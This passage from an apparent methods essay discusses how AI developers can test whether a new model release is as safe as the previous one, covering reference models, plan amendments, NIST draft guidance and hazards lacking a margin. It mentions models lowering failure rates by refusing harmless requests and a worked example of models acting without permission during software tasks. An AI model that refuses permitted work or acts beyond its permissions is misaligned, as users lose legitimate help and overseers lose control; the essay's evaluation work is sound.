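The U.S. Code contains a rule of this kind for medical devices. A company can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If the predicate's maker has since modified it under a change control plan, the FDA may compare the new device only with the version it cleared or approved before those changes. This keeps modifications that the agency never reviewed individually from becoming the new standard. The rule doesn't prevent drift through a chain of separately cleared devices, each serving as the predicate for the next.

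A fixed reference can also become too easy to match. On sexual content involving minors, OpenAI's August model would easily pass against the original GPT-5.5 Instant, even though it did far worse than the May update. The developer should therefore update the reference when, and only when, a release is clearly safer, meaning that the whole interval for the difference is below zero. Always adopting the best score so far could make a lucky test result the reference. The developer should also report the comparison with the previous release, because users will notice that change.

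Moving the reference only toward safety has a drawback. A model can get a very low failure rate by refusing harmless requests too, and every later model would then have to match that rate. The developer may have a good case for returning to a less cautious reference, but it should make that case openly and in the log rather than let the standard slip back through a series of small steps.

### When the plan has to change

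New hazards will appear after the developer has fixed its plan. Users may discover a new kind of attack, or the model may do something in testing that the plan doesn't cover. Ignoring such a hazard because it wasn't in the plan would defeat the plan's purpose.

The solution is to let new information count only against the new model. A newly discovered hazard can stop a release or make the developer withdraw a claim, but it can't turn a failure into a pass. To claim that the new model is also as safe as the old one with respect to that hazard, the developer writes a new plan and collects new data. Similarly, a medical device company may need to make a new submission for a change outside its authorized plan.

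Gringras had to amend a plan for a different reason. The study had registered a set of questions to test sycophancy, but they turned out not to measure a safety property. Gringras registered an addendum with a proper sycophancy benchmark and kept the original questions as a control, to try the same scaffolds on a task with no safety content. Readers can see both the mistake and the correction. If Gringras had quietly replaced the questions, nobody could have ruled out that the first set was dropped because its results were inconvenient.

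The log also has to cover decisions that look like technical details. Gringras lists 29 analysis choices that a researcher could have made differently. In a check of five exploratory findings, replacing the AI judge with a simple search for refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. A developer that can choose its grader after seeing the scores has little need to change the margin to get the result it wants.

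### Singh's five lines and NIST's draft

Singh's audit of compressed models ends in a much shorter standard. It asks anyone who claims that two models are equivalent to

1. declare a margin,
2. run the paired equivalence test at that margin,
3. report churn (the discordance) next to the difference in average score,
4. compare the sample size with the size required, and
5. release the result for each test item.

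Singh illustrates the standard with the comparison of GPTQ and AWQ on school mathematics. The usual report would give the two scores and their difference. A report that followed the standard would also give the 2-point margin and the discordance, and state that the test had too few problems. The best argument for the standard is that these additions require no new experiment.

The example is incomplete because Singh reports a 95% interval of −2.24 to +1.34 points but not the result of the equivalence test, which uses the 90% interval. Rescaling the 95% interval puts the lower end of the 90% interval within a few hundredths of a point of the −2 margin, so the test could have passed or failed.

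Singh's third and fifth lines belong in a safety report too. A developer can publish the numbers of the prompts each model failed and let an outside evaluator read the full prompts and answers. It can't publish the 9,900 attacks with the answers they produced, because some of the attacks work.

The ten-item plan adds what a reader needs to decide whether the claim matters. Under the five lines, a developer could declare a margin of 10 points without explaining it, compare the new model with last month's, use a test that can't detect any difference, and release the model after an inconclusive result. Safety claims need the longer list. Singh wrote the five-line standard for claims about compression, where a short list makes sense because the reference model is obvious and a mistake usually means some loss of accuracy.

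Official guidance on AI evaluations has so far focused on how to run and report them. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. As Smith (2026) summarizes the advice in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results, then make models comparable, report confidence intervals and avoid claims that go beyond the test. These practices would improve a comparison of two models, but neither NIST's announcement nor Smith's summary mentions a margin for calling the models equivalent.

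Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, points out that an average score treats all failures as equal, even when one agent returns an answer in the wrong format and another deletes a database. The researchers want evaluators to report how severe the failures are and to repeat each task, since an agent often succeeds on one run and fails on the next. The measure in a safety plan therefore has to define which answers count as harmful. If those answers differ a lot in severity, the worst ones need their own margin.

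The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network that publishes guidance on AI evaluations, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and tests of safeguards, including refusal tests. Developers therefore can't rely on it to determine whether a new model refuses harmful requests as reliably as the old one.

### Hazards without a defensible margin

For some hazards, nobody will be able to justify a numerical margin. The harm may be too new, or there may be no way to translate test scores into real-world consequences. For example, a model might act without permission during long software tasks. Any such action could be harmless or disastrous, so a developer can't say how many per month are tolerable.

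The developer should then report the interval, or a data-dependent margin at a confidence level that it fixed beforehand, and not call the models equivalent. Suppose that it gives both models the same 2,000 tasks. The January model acts without permission in 20 of them and the new model in 26, with 38 tasks on which they differ. The report could print:

> In long software tasks, the new model acted without permission 1.3% of the time and the January model did so 1.0% of the time. At 95% confidence, the new model's rate is at most 0.8 percentage points higher. We have no basis for calling a difference of that size acceptable, so we do not claim that the two models are equally safe in this respect.

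The developer should avoid "comparable", "similar" and "no significant difference" here too, because readers will take them to mean "equivalent". It may still release the model, but it must justify the release separately, for example by citing a safeguard that limits what the model can do without approval.

Before the test, the plan should list the hazards that have no margin and explain why each has none. Otherwise a developer might report only a bound for every hazard, which would make it impossible to fail. The listed hazards can't count as passes either, so a developer with even one of them can't claim that its new model is as safe overall.
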